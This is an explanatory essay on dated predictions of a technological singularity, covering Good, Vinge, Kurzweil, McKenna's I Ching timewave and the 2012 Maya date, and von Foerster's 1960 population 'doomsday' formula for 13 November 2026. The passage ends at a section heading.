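# Is a Singularity Near? The Claimed Dates from 2012 to 2045 and the Case for Living at the End of History

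## What does it mean to put a date on the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually through machines more intelligent than people, becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting fail. Computer scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea under that name since the 1980s, and several have given it a date. The best known is 2045, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Two others that often appear beside it are 21 December 2012, when the writer Terence McKenna expected history to end, and 13 November 2026, when a formula for world population published by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues reaches infinity.

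These authors were not all predicting the same thing, and we can check a date only if we know what is supposed to happen on it. So it helps to establish what "singularity" has meant and which kinds of curve can yield a date before looking at how each author reached his.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Histories of the word "singularity" usually begin with *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by von Neumann's friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

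This one sentence, paraphrased by Ulam, is thin evidence for what von Neumann believed, and it doesn't show which of the two men used the word. Ulam gave no date for the conversation or the singularity, and he did not mention intelligent machines. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste. In the finished memoir, he also wrote that von Neumann had been amazingly good at forecasting the political events that led to the Second World War and the war's military course, but afterwards thought a new calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not come.

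The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into this history. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

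Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to this idea, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good at length, including his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

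Vinge was predicting the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He expected the event within thirty years, mostly because of that trend. AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising things "in thirty years", so he also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

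With that window, Vinge was reporting what would surprise him. He did not calculate it or attach a probability to it. He also described what failure would look like. Hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complexity of chip design, leaving very powerful machines that never wake up. In the notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) added further signs of failure, such as the collapse of large software projects, and called the singularity "not at all a sure thing". He also explained that he had borrowed the name from mathematics, where it marks a place at which some regularity breaks down, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

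### Which curves have a date on them

Some of the other dates do involve an infinity, and here the difference between two kinds of growth matters a great deal.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 40 years. It reaches 2 after 40 years, 4 after 80 and 1,024 after 400. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every moment, so an exponential curve has no special date. A forecaster can get a year from the curve only by first choosing a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the case for that year depends on the case for the threshold.

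In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, the first doubling might take 40 years, the next 20, then 10, then 5, and so on.

| Size reached | Every doubling takes 40 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 4 | 80 years | 60 years |
| 8 | 120 years | 70 years |
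| 16 | 160 years | 75 years |
| 1,024 | 400 years | 80 years less about 29 days |
| 1,048,576 | 800 years | 80 years less about 40 minutes |

The sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … gets arbitrarily close to 80 without passing it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the 80-year mark. The size after *t* years is 80/(80 − *t*), and at *t* = 80 this formula divides by zero. This is called a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the formula and may or may not correspond to anything in the world.

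One equation covers both kinds of growth. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives it in his survey *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), writing the growth of knowledge *X* as *X*′ = *gX*^φ, where *X*′ is the speed of growth, *g* is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, even slightly, knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date. The example in the table has φ = 2.

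The date is very sensitive to that exponent. If the first doubling still takes 40 years, lowering φ from 2 to 1.5 moves the infinity from year 80 to about year 137, and lowering it to 1.1 moves it to about year 597. Two people can therefore agree on the first doubling time and on faster-than-exponential growth, but predict dates centuries apart.

Some economists have rejected in advance any equation that reaches infinity at a finite date, because infinite knowledge is impossible by then, and have concluded that knowledge can only grow exponentially. Sandberg thinks this rules out too much. A model may describe the present and the near future well, then stop applying before the predicted date because some factor it omits takes over. He cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".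 This seems the most defensible reading. If a hyperbola fits the data, the pattern must break by the predicted date at the latest, but the formula doesn't show whether a leap or a slowdown will follow.

The same arithmetic turns up in arguments about AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work and that human-level AI systems do the designing. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings finishes within four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop the process short of infinity, but he thinks they probably lie far above the human level. The argument gives an interval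 but no calendar date, because the four years begin whenever human-level AI arrives.

### Five events under one name

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Judging the dates requires distinguishing five things people have called the singularity.

A date for the singularity can mark the point where a formula goes to infinity. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, reports in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that extrapolating a hyperbolic model of social and technological progress gives a singularity around 2040. He interprets this as the moment when the internet becomes a "global brain" for humanity. That interpretation needs its own support, because a growth curve does not specify what kind of organisation will emerge.

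Vinge is associated above all with the idea of the singularity as a limit on prediction. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version of this idea with chess, in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). To know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, people cannot predict what minds smarter than theirs will do. The date of a singularity in this sense depends on who is forecasting. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers could already feel an opaque wall across the future, though by his own account the smarter machines were still years away.

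Chalmers treats Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity." He separates three levels within it. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A forecast may concern any of these. Vinge's window is for AI+. Kurzweil dates human-level AI well over a decade before the singularity, and people who quote him often confuse the two dates.

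Kurzweil's 2045 belongs chiefly to a fourth idea, the merger of people with machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about long-term technological change, describes his singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Vinge's intimate interfaces would also join people to machines, and he thought this route was probably easier than AI alone. Merger and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines might improve rapidly while nobody merges with them, or people might gradually merge with machines that improve at a modest pace.

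Another of the five meanings is the end of history, which was McKenna's subject. One can also read it in Ulam's sentence and in Vinge's warning that the human era would end. It is the most dramatic of the five and the hardest to test, unless the author names something observable that must stop.

Vinge's window ends in 2030. If a laboratory built a machine in 2029 that outdid the best human at every intellectual task, Vinge would have been right about his event, even if each further improvement proved harder than the last and the machine got better only slowly. But there would have been no explosion, merger or infinity, and history would continue. Conversely, an author's arithmetic may be flawless and his formula may go to infinity on a certain day without anything unusual happening that day.

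Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that the modest versions of these ideas fit together but the strong versions conflict. For example, predicting conditions in 2099 by extending today's smooth hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable and the claim that an explosion would leave the old curve behind. Some writers have also used "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of an explosion.

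The dates below refer to different events. Fisher and Severini recovered the earliest from the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated a law from the growth of coal extraction and then extended it to thought.

| Author | Year of proposal | Proposed date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 2025 or earlier | Acceleration of coal use, extended to thought |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 13 November 2026 | Hyperbola fitted to world population |
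| Good | 1965 | By the end of the twentieth century | Personal judgement of likelihood |
| Terence McKenna | 1970s, later revised | 21 December 2012 | Curve derived from the order of the I Ching hexagrams |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Trend in computer hardware |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Trend in computer hardware |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Exponential trends in computing |
| Heylighen | 2007 | About 2040 | Hyperbolic model of social and technological growth |

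Several of these dates fall within a few decades of one another, but that is weak evidence that they are right. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil all relied on much the same record of improving hardware, so their dates are not independent. Chalmers objected in 2010 that hardware was a poor guide because the bottleneck was software, and Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article obsolete. The population curve and the hexagrams concern other things altogether, so their dates cannot confirm the hardware-based ones or each other.

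### Four claims in one sentence

People who cite these dates often want to claim more broadly that this is the final moment before transformation. That combines four claims: a transformation will come; it is near; it will change the species, so that humanity is no longer the same kind of being or no longer the leading intelligence on Earth; and nothing comparable will follow it. Each can be true even if the next is false, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

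Others have also divided the thesis into parts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat the arrival of human-level AI this century and the explosion that may follow it as two separate possibilities. Chalmers splits his argument into premises, each with a time attached and each subject to "defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. On the first two claims, then, he thought a transformation would probably come but doubted that it was near in the sense most people who name dates intend.

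No one can test the claim that a singularity is near until it gives a date or a range of dates. Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries, which is too loose for anyone who expects a singularity on a particular day.

A transformation could also be real and near without changing the species. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, technology would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. That change would be on the scale of industrialisation or beyond, but people would still be in charge of it. Rising output or automated jobs can therefore support the claim that a transformation is under way without supporting the claim that it will change the species.

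These authors argue least for the claim of finality, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism most of them propose. Good's "last invention" is the last one that people need to make, and on his account the machines go on inventing. Vinge expected the new intelligences to create still greater ones on shorter and shorter time scales. If they are right, the first superhuman machine begins a series of upheavals, and later ones may be far larger than the first. Finality fits better with the S-shaped curve, on which a civilisation passes once through its period of fastest change and then settles near some ceiling. Anyone who claims both runaway improvement and finality has to explain what stops the improvement.

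A reader can find each of the four claims likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because all four must hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the first claim has a probability of 70 per cent, and that each later claim has a probability of 70 per cent if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then about 24 per cent.

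## Where did the date 21 December 2012 come from?

Of the three best-known dates, only 21 December 2012 has passed. It drew on the timewave and the Long Count. The timewave is a curve that Terence McKenna built from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and read as a chart of "novelty" through history. The Long Count is an ancient Maya calendar in which a large unit of time ended on that day. Anyone can recompute the timewave's precise shape, but the shape doesn't determine a date, and McKenna supplied the date himself.

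### From the Amazon to 384 numbers

In 1971 McKenna and his younger brother Dennis travelled to La Chorrera in the Colombian Amazon. There they took heavy doses of mushrooms, marijuana and the plant brew ayahuasca, according to the journalist John Horgan's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (Scientific American, 2012). McKenna later said that a higher intelligence, the "Logos", had told him to look in the I Ching for a map of time.

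McKenna first applied his wave to his own life. St John (2023), in *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism*, an extract from a biography, reports that the original wave lasted 64 days and started from the death of McKenna's mother, Hazelle. McKenna also expected a cosmic ending at a set interval after her death, but it did not come. He later extended the wave to world history.

The I Ching contains 64 hexagrams, which are figures of six lines, each broken or unbroken. Their traditional order, the King Wen sequence, arranges them in pairs. The second hexagram of a pair is usually the first turned upside down. Eight hexagrams look the same upside down, and the sequence pairs each of these with the hexagram that has broken lines where it has unbroken ones, and unbroken lines where it has broken ones.

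McKenna counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first has six unbroken lines and the second six broken ones, so the first count is 6. The next two counts are 2 and 4. He also counted the change from the last hexagram back to the first, which gave him 64 numbers in all.

McKenna's 1987 article *Temporal Resonance* points out three features of these numbers. 48 are even and 16 are odd, none is a five, and if you graph them and rotate a copy of the graph by 180 degrees, the two graphs fit together at the ends. McKenna had a computer generate more than 27,000 random orders with the same pairing rule. Only four, or about 1 in 6,750, had all three features, and he concluded that somebody had arranged the sequence deliberately. Another version of his text, *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams*, repeats the computer results but puts the rarity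 at 1 in 3,770, which does not follow from them.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because McKenna studied the sequence before choosing which features to test for. Most orderings of 64 objects will have some rare feature if one searches long enough. Even if ancient scholars arranged the hexagrams with care, that is no reason to think they were recording the course of history.

The next step was McKenna's invention. He treated the double graph, forward and rotated, as if it were a single line of a hexagram. Since a hexagram has six lines, he set six copies end to end. A hexagram also consists of two three-line halves, called trigrams, so he laid two copies, each three times as large, over the six. Finally, he added one copy six times as large for the hexagram as a whole. The resulting figure has 6 × 64 = 384 positions along its length.

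At each position, the procedure measures the gap between the forward and backward graphs, and the difference between their slopes, for each of the three sizes of copy. It multiplies these values by 1, 3 or 6, depending on the size, then adds up the gaps and the slope differences separately. It drops any minus sign from each total and adds the two totals together. At position 10, for example, the gaps are 5, 1 and 0, so their total is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8. The slope differences are −2, −1 and 0, so their total is −2 − 3 + 0 = −5, which becomes 5. The number for position 10 is therefore 8 + 5 = 13.

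This worked example uses a formula from the British mathematician Matthew Watkins, who condensed McKenna's many steps into one expression. Watkins (2010) was not impressed by the steps, observing that there are countless ways to turn the hexagrams into a graph and that someone else with the same inspiration could have produced an entirely different graph.

### The same pattern at every scale

Peter Meyer, a programmer who began working with McKenna in the mid-1980s, turned the 384 numbers into a function of time. *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave* (Meyer, 1999) sets it out. Let *v*(*x*) be the 384 numbers, joined by straight lines and repeated end to end. The height of the timewave *x* days before the end is then

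*y*(*x*) = … + *v*(64*x*)/64 + *v*(*x*) + 64 *v*(*x*/64) + 64² *v*(*x*/64²) + …

with infinitely many terms in both directions. Each term is a copy of the same pattern, 64 times longer and 64 times taller than the one before it. One copy lasts 384 days, the next 24,576 days (about 67.3 years) and the next 1,572,864 days (about 4,306 years). In the other direction the copies shrink to six days, then to a little over two hours, and so on.

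Meyer named this step the fractal transform. Replacing *x* with 64*x* moves every term along one place and makes the total 64 times as large, so *y*(64*x*) = 64 *y*(*x*). The 384 days before the end therefore have the same ups and downs as the last 67 years and the last 4,306 years. The sum stays finite because the first three of the 384 numbers are zero, so the very long copies add nothing near the end.

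McKenna interpreted a fall in the curve as a rise in novelty, by which he meant connectedness or complexity, and a climb as a return to habit. He also thought stretches of the curve with the same shape were in "resonance", so that events in one echoed events in the other. He believed the 1980s resonated with the last years of Rome and the start of the Dark Ages.

The curve reaches zero only at *x* = 0, the zero date. Because *x* is the number of days before that date, a user has to choose the date before applying the formula to history. The formula works just as well if the end falls in 1850 or 3000. Meyer (2014) states in *The Zero Date Reconsidered* that the theory does not imply 21 December 2012 or any other date.

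A formula without a built-in date can still yield one if someone fits it to data. Fitting a hyperbola, for instance, can estimate the year in which the curve reaches infinity. To get a date from the timewave this way, McKenna would have needed a series of novelty measurements made without looking at the curve. He had only his own sense of which events were novel.

### How McKenna chose the day

McKenna wrote in 1987 that he chose 22 December 2012 because it gave the wave the "best fit" with history. He said he learned only later, to his amazement, that the Maya cycle ended on the same date. Watkins had assumed that the date was calculated, and was disappointed to find that McKenna had slid the curve back and forth along the timeline until it seemed to match.

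Meyer's *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory* quotes an earlier text that points to a more specific method. The passage comes from *The Invisible Landscape*, which the McKenna brothers published in 1975. It assumes that a new epoch began in 1945, with the atomic bomb and the end of the Second World War, so that a cycle of just over 67 years would end "around the year 2012", but it doesn't give a day.

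Meyer's 2014 article reconstructs the calculation. McKenna assumed that each of the wave's natural cycles begins with an event of great novelty, and that history was accelerating so fast that the end must come early in the twenty-first century. He therefore looked for a suitable event one 67-year cycle earlier and settled on the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The cycle is 64 × 384 = 24,576 days. Sixty-seven calendar years from Hiroshima take up 24,472 of them and end on 6 August 2012. The remaining 104 days lead to 18 November 2012. (Watkins gives 16 November, but the sum does not support him.)

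According to Meyer, McKenna then moved the date by about a month, influenced by the Maya calendar. He usually spoke of 22 December because he thought it was the winter solstice. The 2012 solstice fell on 21 December, which Meyer (1999), in *History of the Timewave Zero Software*, says became the program's default date in 1990.

The two accounts conflict over whether the Maya date confirmed McKenna's choice or helped to determine it. The 1975 passage supports him on the year, since 1945 plus 67 is 2012 without any reference to the Maya calendar. But the Hiroshima sum gives a day in November, and nobody has produced a measure by which late December fits better. Meyer worked closely with McKenna and had no reason to discredit the theory, so his version is more credible on this point. If it is right, the agreement between the two dates is worthless as evidence, because McKenna had adjusted one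 to match the other.

Hiroshima was a poor anchor because, as Meyer found, the curve starts a climb into habit 24,576 days before the zero date, whichever zero date is chosen. A surge of novelty at the start of a 67-year cycle should appear as a plunge. Moving the end to 21 December shifts the whole curve by 33 days and leaves Hiroshima on a stretch with no major movement.

A different anchor event gives a different date. Meyer suggests the assassination of John F. Kennedy as an alternative within the same period. He also tries two shorter intervals, and both lead back to steep falls in the curve.

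| Anchor event | Days added | Zero date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 24,576 | 18 November 2012 |
| Kennedy assassination, 22 November 1963 | 24,576 | 6 March 2031 |
| End of the dollar's link to gold, 15 August 1971 | 16,384 | 23 June 2016 |
| Arab oil embargo, 17 October 1973 | 16,384 | 26 August 2018 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 6,144 | 8 July 2018 |

Meyer also tried to derive a date from the assassinations of Julius Caesar and Kennedy, two events that might be in resonance. The equation gave 28 September 1995, which was by then nearly two decades in the past, so he gave up the pairing. He rejected the result only because the world had not ended, which illustrates how little the method constrains the answer.

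### The half twist

Meyer found a different kind of problem in 1994, when he tried to rebuild the 384 numbers from McKenna's description and did not get the numbers in the 1975 book. To get them, he had to reverse the sign of half of the 64 slope differences, a step McKenna had never mentioned. In a footnote to the software manual, Meyer called it the "mysterious 'half twist'" and left the reason for it to further research. He recalls in a note to a reprint of *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?* (Watkins, 1996) that when he asked McKenna about the step, McKenna had no memory of it. It may have been McKenna's idea or that of the programmers who calculated the first wave on a Berkeley mainframe.

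Watkins found the footnote while studying the manual. He had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics and admired much of McKenna's other work. In January 1996 the two met at Palenque, a Maya site in Mexico, and went through the construction over several days. Watkins told McKenna that he must either justify the half twist or abandon the theory.

Position 40 shows the effect of the half twist. The three slope differences there are −3, −1 and 1, which become −3, −3 and 6 after weighting and add up to zero. The gaps contribute 23, so the number should be 23. The half twist reverses the sign of the first difference, so the sum becomes 3 − 3 + 6 = 6 and the number becomes 29.

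The reversal switches off and on again further along the curve, every 32 positions for the smallest copies, every 96 for the middle ones and every 192 for the largest. So two places where the graphs have the same shape can receive different numbers only because of their positions. McKenna argued at Palenque that the half twist preserved a geometric property of the figure, though he could not define it mathematically. Watkins replied that the step destroys any such property, since the result no longer depends on the local shape.

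By Watkins's account, McKenna eventually conceded that the theory had "no basis in rational thought". He also looked at the wave without the half twist and agreed that it did not seem to chart novelty as the original had. This matters more than the algebra because the historical matches had been the main reason to take the curve seriously, and they belonged to a curve that contained an error.

McKenna's concession did not last. He published Watkins's critique on his website with a friendly introduction, but he also looked for a way to repair the wave. In a reply, *Watkins Answered*, he returned to the basic graph and began assigning values to its thirteen types of line segment. He also told Watkins that the wave had shown its largest surge of novelty so far in the spring of 1996, around the time they met, and so might have predicted its own downfall.

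In November 1997 McKenna announced what he called a bombshell. The physicist John Sheliak had expressed the whole construction in vector algebra, without the half twist, and the revised wave supposedly fitted history much better than the old one. Meyer checked the new numbers by running his own program with the half twist removed. He reports in *WEN_GRPH* that his numbers did not match Sheliak's. Sheliak had changed something else, and Meyer came to doubt that the revision was a correction of McKenna's procedure.

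Meyer's own, simpler defence in *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal* is to leave out the half twist and accept the slightly different numbers that result. The curve is then quite similar to the original and agrees with McKenna's written description. This repairs the inconsistency that Watkins found, but the historical evidence has to be gathered again, and Meyer admits that the old matches "might or might not" survive.

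Sheliak's wave repairs less because it replaces the original curve. The claim that it fits history better is also awkward for the theory, since McKenna had spent more than twenty years showing audiences how well the first wave matched. If a wave with different numbers matches even better, either those demonstrations were mistaken or the matching is so loose that many jagged curves would pass.

The second explanation seems more likely, because novelty has no agreed measure. An article on Meyer's website, *The "Battle of Hastings" Timewave Zero Resonance*, used the wave to forecast that an event as novel as the battle of 1066, probably a military one, would occur in the last three weeks of October 2008. No such battle took place. A supporter could still point to the financial crisis, which had been under way for weeks, or to the American presidential election a few days later, and the theory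 would rule out neither. Meyer sees some merit in the complaint that the theory is vague and untestable.

### How a Maya anniversary became the end of the world

The Long Count is a running count of days. Its largest commonly written unit, the b'ak'tun, lasts 144,000 days, or about 394 years. According to the podcast Skeptoid, the count passed from 12.19.19.17.19 to 13.0.0.0.0 on 21 December 2012, much as a car's odometer rolls over. The Maya also wrote 13.0.0.0.0 for the mythological date from which they counted, which corresponds to 11 August 3114 BC. The two dates are 13 b'ak'tuns, or 1,872,000 days, apart.

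In Maya Decipherment's *Q & A about 2012* (2009), the epigrapher David Stuart describes the date as an anniversary in a Maya calendar count that continues far beyond it. Only one known ancient inscription, from the destroyed site of Tortuguero, refers to the 2012 date. Its last signs are damaged, and Stuart had come to doubt his earlier reading, in which a god descends. He is confident that no ancient Maya text claims the world would end. In a comment below the article, Stanley Guenter adds that scribes at Palenque counted 20 b'ak'tuns to the next higher unit, so that unit would not advance until 4772.

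Stuart blames the apocalyptic prediction on Hollywood and New Age writers, beginning with the novelist Frank Waters in 1975. *A Critical History of 2012 Mythology*, by the anthropologist Hoopes, shows that academics had made apocalyptic claims before Waters did. Early Maya scholars had written of a final flood and the destruction of the world. In his popular 1966 book *The Maya*, the archaeologist Michael Coe gave a future date for the end of the cycle and associated it with "Armageddon". His first date was 24 December 2011, which he later corrected to 23 December 2012. Hoopes's account is more convincing because Waters took the 2011 date from Coe.

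The art historian José Argüelles gave the date a spiritual meaning. He named the year 2012 in a 1975 book. The exact day first appeared in the scholarly literature in 1983, in an appendix to a standard textbook on the Maya. In *The Mayan Factor* (1987), Argüelles claimed that on 21 December 2012 a beam of energy from the centre of the galaxy would bring an age of peace. He also expected visits from "galactic ambassadors" in 1992 or 1993. The writer John Major Jenkins drew on Argüelles and the McKennas to argue that the Maya had aimed their calendar at an alignment between the sun and the centre of the Milky Way, but specialists in ancient astronomy were not persuaded.

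Popular interest took off around 2007. Hoopes counts more than a thousand books on the subject, and the disaster film *2012* came out in 2009. Skeptic's *2012 and counting* relates that by then the prophecy had also merged with an unrelated hoax about a planet called Nibiru that was supposed to return in 2012. The Maya had little part in this, and the journal article *The 2012 Phenomenon* (2006) found that the date was largely unknown among them.

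In the spring of 2012, Ipsos polled some 16,000 people in more than twenty countries for Reuters, and about one in ten agreed that the Maya calendar could mark the end of the world that year. The poll measured belief in a Maya doomsday, not how many people had heard of the timewave or accepted it.

### What McKenna expected, and what happened

In 1987 McKenna wrote that at the zero point the nature of time would change and history would end, as everything in the universe became completely interconnected. He did not predict the floods and earthquakes of the popular books. In a preview of the date, the writer R. U. Sirius describes a world in which whatever people imagine comes to be. In *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012*, Sirius (2012) compares this with Kurzweil's singularity, since McKenna also drew on nanotechnology and virtual reality. In a 1999 lecture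 in New York, McKenna named smarter-than-human AI as one possible trigger.

McKenna sounded more certain to some audiences than to others. On a record he made with the British group The Shamen, he said that history was ending and that his listeners' generation would see the purpose of the cosmos revealed. He was far more guarded when Horgan interviewed him the day after the New York lecture. He called his forecast "a prediction of an unpredictable event" and suggested it might be an intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien visit or an asteroid. Horgan asked whether he really expected it on 21 December 2012. McKenna hesitated and said no. He thought his case was weak because history is not mathematically defined.

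McKenna gave Watkins another reason for keeping the date in circulation. Even if the theory was false, he said, enough people expecting a transformation in 2012 might behave in ways that made one more likely. This is an argument for spreading the belief, but it doesn't support the date itself. Watkins found the argument irresponsible at the time, though he later conceded that McKenna may have had a point.

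McKenna died of a brain tumour in April 2000, more than twelve years before the predicted date. On 21 December 2012 time went on as before, and there was no computer breakthrough, time traveller, alien or asteroid. The forecast allowed for so many possible events that it was hard to refute in advance, but it failed because it required one of them to change reality on that day.

Meyer accepted that the date was wrong but argued that the theory could still work with a better one. He chose 8 July 2018, which he calculated from the attacks of 11 September 2001. After that day also passed, he concluded that there was no evidence for any particular zero date, and that without one the theory could not explain or predict anything.

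## Did population growth point to a singularity in 2026?

McKenna had to supply a date himself because the timewave did not contain one, whereas 13 November 2026 comes from a formula based on publicly available figures. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and found that it goes to infinity late in 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and *Science* published their article on 4 November 1960. For about thirty years afterwards, world population matched or exceeded their curve.

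### From cooperation to infinity

If births exceed deaths by *a* per person each year, a population of *N* people grows by *aN* a year. If *a* is constant, the growth is exponential.

Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. That assumption produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might be an exception because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate are stuck competing with one another. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a two-person game against nature. A larger population then makes a more capable coalition, so *a* rises with *N*. The authors tentatively wrote this as

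*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from data. The population therefore grows at the speed

*N*′ = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*).

The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow the quantity *N*^(−1/*k*), which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change works out as −*a*₀/*k*, which is constant. So it falls in a straight line and must reach zero on some date *t*₀, and when it is zero, *N* is infinite. Turning the result back into a formula for *N* gives

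*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *K* is (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*. The authors named *t*₀ "doomsday". The growth rate at any moment is *k* divided by the years remaining. If *k* is about 1, the population grows by about 1 per cent a year a century before doomsday and 10 per cent a year a decade before it. Each doubling takes roughly half of the time that is left.

The coalition argument gives some reason to think that *a* rises with *N*, but not that *a* follows this particular equation or can rise forever. The paper bases those two claims on the data.

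### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

They collected 24 published estimates of world population, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a stated error of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. In the general growth equation that Sandberg uses, this corresponds to an exponent φ of about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, for which φ is 2.

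Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was reliable because they had to extend the record by only 4 per cent to reach it. They also claimed that the same equation, applied to the evidence available at the time, would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Both arguments are weaker than they sound. The extension covers few years, but it takes the population from three billion to infinity, a range in which nobody had any data. Better historical estimates also undermine the story about the monarchs. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted a related curve to modern estimates for the years up to 1700. That curve reaches infinity in 3130, so a forecaster in 1700 with those figures would have predicted a date eleven centuries after 2026.

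The exact day was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, and according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), which cites a New York Times report from the time, he picked a symbolic day within the range of error. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall on about 13 or 14 November. That may be luck, or the authors may have adjusted the last digits to match. With an error of 5.5 years, they could have chosen any day between 2021 and 2032 without damaging the fit.

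The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out how much of the rest was meant seriously. His *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and never broke character in public. An early plan for the article had humanity "choke" to death, but the published version has our great-great-grandchildren meet the funnier fate of being "squeezed to death". By the formula, there would be one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before the end. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards and found that a lone Adam would have lived 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began.

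When Science sent von Foerster a letter it planned to print, he missed the joke despite his own deadpan humor. He took the letter for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to rewrite in a hurry when he learned of his mistake at the last minute.

The serious part of the article was about controlling population growth. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and he thought people would have to stop the growth deliberately. Followers of Thomas Malthus expected famine, disease or war to check it, but von Foerster thought people were too good at cooperating for that. The article proposes a "peoplo-stat", modelled on a thermostat, that would hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The article mentions heavy taxes on larger families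 as one possible means, but MacEachern finds it unclear about whether the plan involved birth control or coercion.

Their forecast was therefore conditional. The subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the last two millennia. Such a forecast can be correct even if nothing happens on the date, since the condition may fail. But von Foerster and his colleagues went further when they wrote of their "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations.

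Demographers criticized the work. Letters to Science called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the reply defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Dorn and describes some unusual uses of the original article. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as an argument for pesticides, and it appeared in a 1971 abortion case at the US Supreme Court.

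### Where the curve and the world parted

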